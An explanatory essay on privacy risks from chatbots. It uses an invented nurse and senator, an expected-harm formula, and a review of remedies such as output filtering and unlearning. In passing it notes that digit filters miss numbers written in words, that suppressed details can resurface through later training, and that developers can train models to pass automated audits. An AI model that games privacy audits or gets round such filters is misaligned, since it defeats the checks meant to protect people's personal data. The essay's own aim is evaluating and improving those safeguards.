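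Nadia Karam is an invented nurse with no public role. She coaches a girls' football team, and the club's online newsletter prints her mobile number so that parents can call about lifts and cancelled matches. If a chatbot gives the number to a former patient, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it was shared have all changed. Judith Crane, also invented, is a US senator who must publish a yearly statement of her assets and debts so that voters can look for conflicts of interest. A chatbot that summarises the statement for a voter serves the same purpose as the original publication.

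Anyone could open the newsletter containing Karam's number, but a stranger would first have had to learn that she coaches, then find the club and the right issue. A chatbot removes that work. It can also combine the number with the name of her hospital from another page, or repeat the number after the club has taken the newsletter down.

European data protection law takes a similar position. The EDPB notes that publicly accessible data isn't necessarily data that a person has "manifestly made public", which is one of the exceptions that allow organisations to process special categories of data such as religion. When authorities weigh a company's interests against a person's, they may consider what the person could reasonably expect, given factors such as a website's privacy settings and whether the person knows the data is online. Ted adds that the GDPR doesn't exempt public data, and that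 regulators and courts have already set out how search engines and web archives should handle it.

Nissenbaum argues that a new practice must serve the purposes of the setting, however common it becomes. On this view, posting a phone number doesn't imply consent to its use in training, even once everybody knows that developers train on the open web. Parents need to reach their daughters' coach, but that need doesn't justify giving her number to strangers. Contextual integrity is harder to apply when people disagree about the norm. For example, an employer, a victim and someone who has served a sentence may disagree about who should learn of a conviction. The theory shows what has changed in such a case, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is justified.

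### True, false and guessed details

If a chatbot reveals Karam's real number, correcting the chatbot won't make the recipient forget it. A false statement is easier to correct but can do more damage, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen found when ChatGPT called him a murderer. A wrong phone number mainly harms the stranger who owns it.

If a model correctly infers Karam's religion from her surname, it exposes her as much as a memorised fact would. If it is wrong, she may face prejudice against a faith she doesn't hold, and she would have to tell the company what she does believe to get the answer corrected. The EDPB counts as personal data even inaccurate details that a model has inferred statistically.

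VISCHER proposes distinguishing a stored fact from a guess by varying the question and seeing whether the answer changes. The firm asked GPT-4o for the birthday of Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb. At three increasingly random temperature settings, the model answered October 9, 14 and 3, 1987. A reworded question produced October 11. VISCHER concludes that the model associated Schrems with the month and year but was guessing the day. But when asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave October 11 with a relatively high probability. A company that checked only the shorter name could wrongly tell him that it held no full birth date.

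The consistency test is better at exposing guesses than at confirming facts. GPT-4o's answers about famous people's net worth were consistent but almost always wrong. A model can also answer consistently because the answer is common or because the name suggests it, so an auditor should add WikiMem's comparison with similar names.

### A senator and a nurse

To compare these risks, an auditor could estimate the expected harm each time somebody asks a chatbot for a detail:

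expected harm = *d* × [*a* × (1 − *e*) × *T* + (1 − *a*) × *F*]

Here *d* is the chance that the chatbot states a value, *a* is the chance that a stated value is correct, and *e* is the chance that the user would easily have found the correct value elsewhere. *T* and *F* are the severities of a true and a false answer on a scale from 0 to 100, where 5 is a minor annoyance, 20 is discrimination or repeated unwanted calls, and 80 is sustained harassment by someone dangerous. The discount for being easy to find elsewhere applies only to true answers, because a user would seldom have found the same error without the chatbot.

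The table applies this to the religion, net worth and personal mobile number of Crane and Karam. All the figures are invented except the accuracy figures of 8% for Crane's net worth and 42% for Karam's religion, which are based on Staufer and Morehouse's results.

| Detail | Likely origin | *d* | *a* | *e* | *T* | *F* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane's religion | Memorised from many biographies | 95% | 98% | 99% | 2 | 5 | 0.11 |
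| Crane's net worth | Guessed | 80% | 8% | 90% | 2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Crane's phone number | Memorised from a leaked list, or invented | 1% | 50% | 20% | 40 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Karam's religion | Guessed from her name | 30% | 42% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Karam's net worth | Invented | 10% | 2% | 0% | 20 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Karam's phone number | Memorised from newsletters | 0.09% | 100% | 50% | 20 | 10 | 0.009 |

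For Karam's religion, the calculation is 0.30 × [0.42 × 0.80 × 20 + 0.58 × 20], or about 5.5, the highest figure in the table. The model has memorised nothing about her faith, so an audit that counted only memorised facts would have recorded no risk. The chatbot's answer about Crane's religion does almost no harm because it is accurate and every voter can look it up. Her net worth scores higher because the chatbot is usually wrong about it, and a link to her financial statement would remove most of that risk.

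Whether a detail was memorised or guessed affects the risk factors and the choice of remedy, though it isn't a separate factor itself. Memorised details tend to be accurate and to reappear when another user asks. A guess based on a surname can recur for everyone with that surname, and deleting one person's records won't prevent it.

The chance of disclosure also depends on the product. Adding web search to the same model could raise *d* for Karam's number, while a filter could lower it. Barberá and Popa-Fabre therefore recommend assessing the model separately from the system built around it.

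### What the average conceals

Karam's phone number has the lowest score in the table, 0.09%, about 600 times lower than the score for her religion. But the auditor hasn't tested Karam herself, so this is an average over all nurses. Suppose the model has memorised the number of one nurse in 1,000 and gives it in nine requests out of ten, but refuses to answer for the other 999. The average would still be 0.09%, but the risk would be 90% for that nurse and zero for the others.

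Suppose that Karam is the one, and that a former patient has been harassing her. The club has taken down its old newsletters, so his chance of finding the number elsewhere is only 10%. If he asks the chatbot, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 80, or about 65, which is 7,200 times the score in the table. A factor of 1,000 comes from memorised numbers being concentrated in a few people, 4 from the greater severity, and 1.8 from the newsletters' removal. Removing them made the number harder to find, but it also made the chatbot a more important source for anyone still looking.

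Adding up the scores would hide her case again, because enough trivial errors about a senator will outweigh almost any danger to a nurse. If 10,000 people ask about Crane's net worth, their requests total about 37,000 points, while the request from Karam's former patient adds 65.

Ted similarly argues that failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale collection would put half a million at risk, and that the worst harm falls on people who are already vulnerable. Ted recommends manual audits by experts who try to break the system, because automated tests detect only known patterns and developers can train models to pass them. Developers can still use expected harm to decide which common errors to fix first, but they also need a separate limit on the risk to any one person, as the EDPB's test requires. A random sample isn't enough to find people like Karam, so auditors would have to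 work with organisations that support victims of stalking and domestic violence.

### Remedies after release

Developers can respond to a request for correction or erasure in several ways, but most of them leave something behind:

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Taking down the web page | The page from live search and later crawls | Copies elsewhere and the detail in existing models |
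| Correcting an answer | The false statement, when the system recognises the question | The links between words that produced it |
| Blocking output | The detail from most replies | The detail in the parameters |
| Unlearning | Ideally, the detail's effect on the model | A detail that has only become less likely to appear |
| Retraining without the detail | The memorised detail from the new model | Older models and correct guesses |

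Correction is difficult because a model has no single entry to edit. Barberá and Popa-Fabre warn that it is hard to guarantee when outputs are probabilistic. Ted would instead show people where their details appear in the training text and offer to erase them. A list of corrections to the training text would break whenever the text changed, and people could abuse a right to dictate answers. Crane, for example, could try to "correct" an accurate report about her finances. But with erasure, someone like Holmen would get no answer about himself instead of an accurate one.

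To erase a person's details, Ted suggests that developers filter them out of future training runs, remove them from live search results, and train the model to respond as if it had never seen the person. The last step changes the model's behaviour without necessarily removing the details, and Ted acknowledges that the result will be imperfect.

Blocking output is the fastest remedy, and it may also satisfy the law if the Hamburg DPA is right that people's rights apply only to inputs and outputs. But a filter for ten consecutive digits can miss the same number written in words. A model may also refuse to give a person's number but still identify the person from the number, as Gemini did in Novak's test. To block Karam's number, the company also has to keep some record of it. And if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, users can run it without the filter.

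Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as though it had never seen a personal detail, usually through further training or direct edits to the model. One proposed method uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features, so that researchers can find the part responsible for the detail. They might then weaken a feature that seems linked to phone numbers and check whether the model becomes less likely to produce the true number.

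In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that this check is unreliable. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each containing a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They then tried to suppress each kind of detail at three depths in each model, which gave 36 cases. By the usual measure, 17 of them looked successful.

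The researchers next compared each edit with a random change of the same size. They counted an edit as a clear success only if it had at least five times the effect of the random change and pushed the correct tokens down the model's ranking. Only one edit passed, which targeted names in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In one layer of Gemma 2, random changes suppressed all four kinds of detail more than the chosen edits did. Most of the apparent successes could therefore have come from disturbing the model in general rather than from finding where it stored the detail. Two of the edits that failed the stricter criteria also lowered scores on medical and general knowledge tests by 12 to 34 points, while the one that passed changed them by at most one point.

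A model can still reproduce a detail after a suppression that counts as successful. The usual measure required the average log-probability of the correct tokens to fall by at least 0.3, which is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about 0.74. Suppose the model gives each correct digit of Karam's ten-digit number a probability of 0.9. A fall of exactly 0.3 lowers this to 0.67, so random sampling would produce the full number in about 2% of attempts instead of 35%. But each correct digit is still the most likely one, so greedy decoding would produce the number every time.

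Lee and colleagues didn't test whether someone could recover a suppressed detail afterwards. Borkar and colleagues found in 2025 that later training can bring out a memorised detail, an effect called assisted memorisation, which suggests that suppressed details can sometimes be recovered. To check an unlearning method, a developer could fine-tune the treated model on unrelated customer records and do the same to a model never trained on Karam's number. If only the treated model then produced the number, the unlearning had only hidden it.

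Retraining without the number is the most dependable way to remove it, but it is expensive and can shift some of the risk to other people with similar names. For Karam, the developer should immediately block the number in both directions and in live search results, and leave it out of the next model's training text. Once the new model is ready, the developer should also withdraw the older one, because every copy of it still in use will contain the number.
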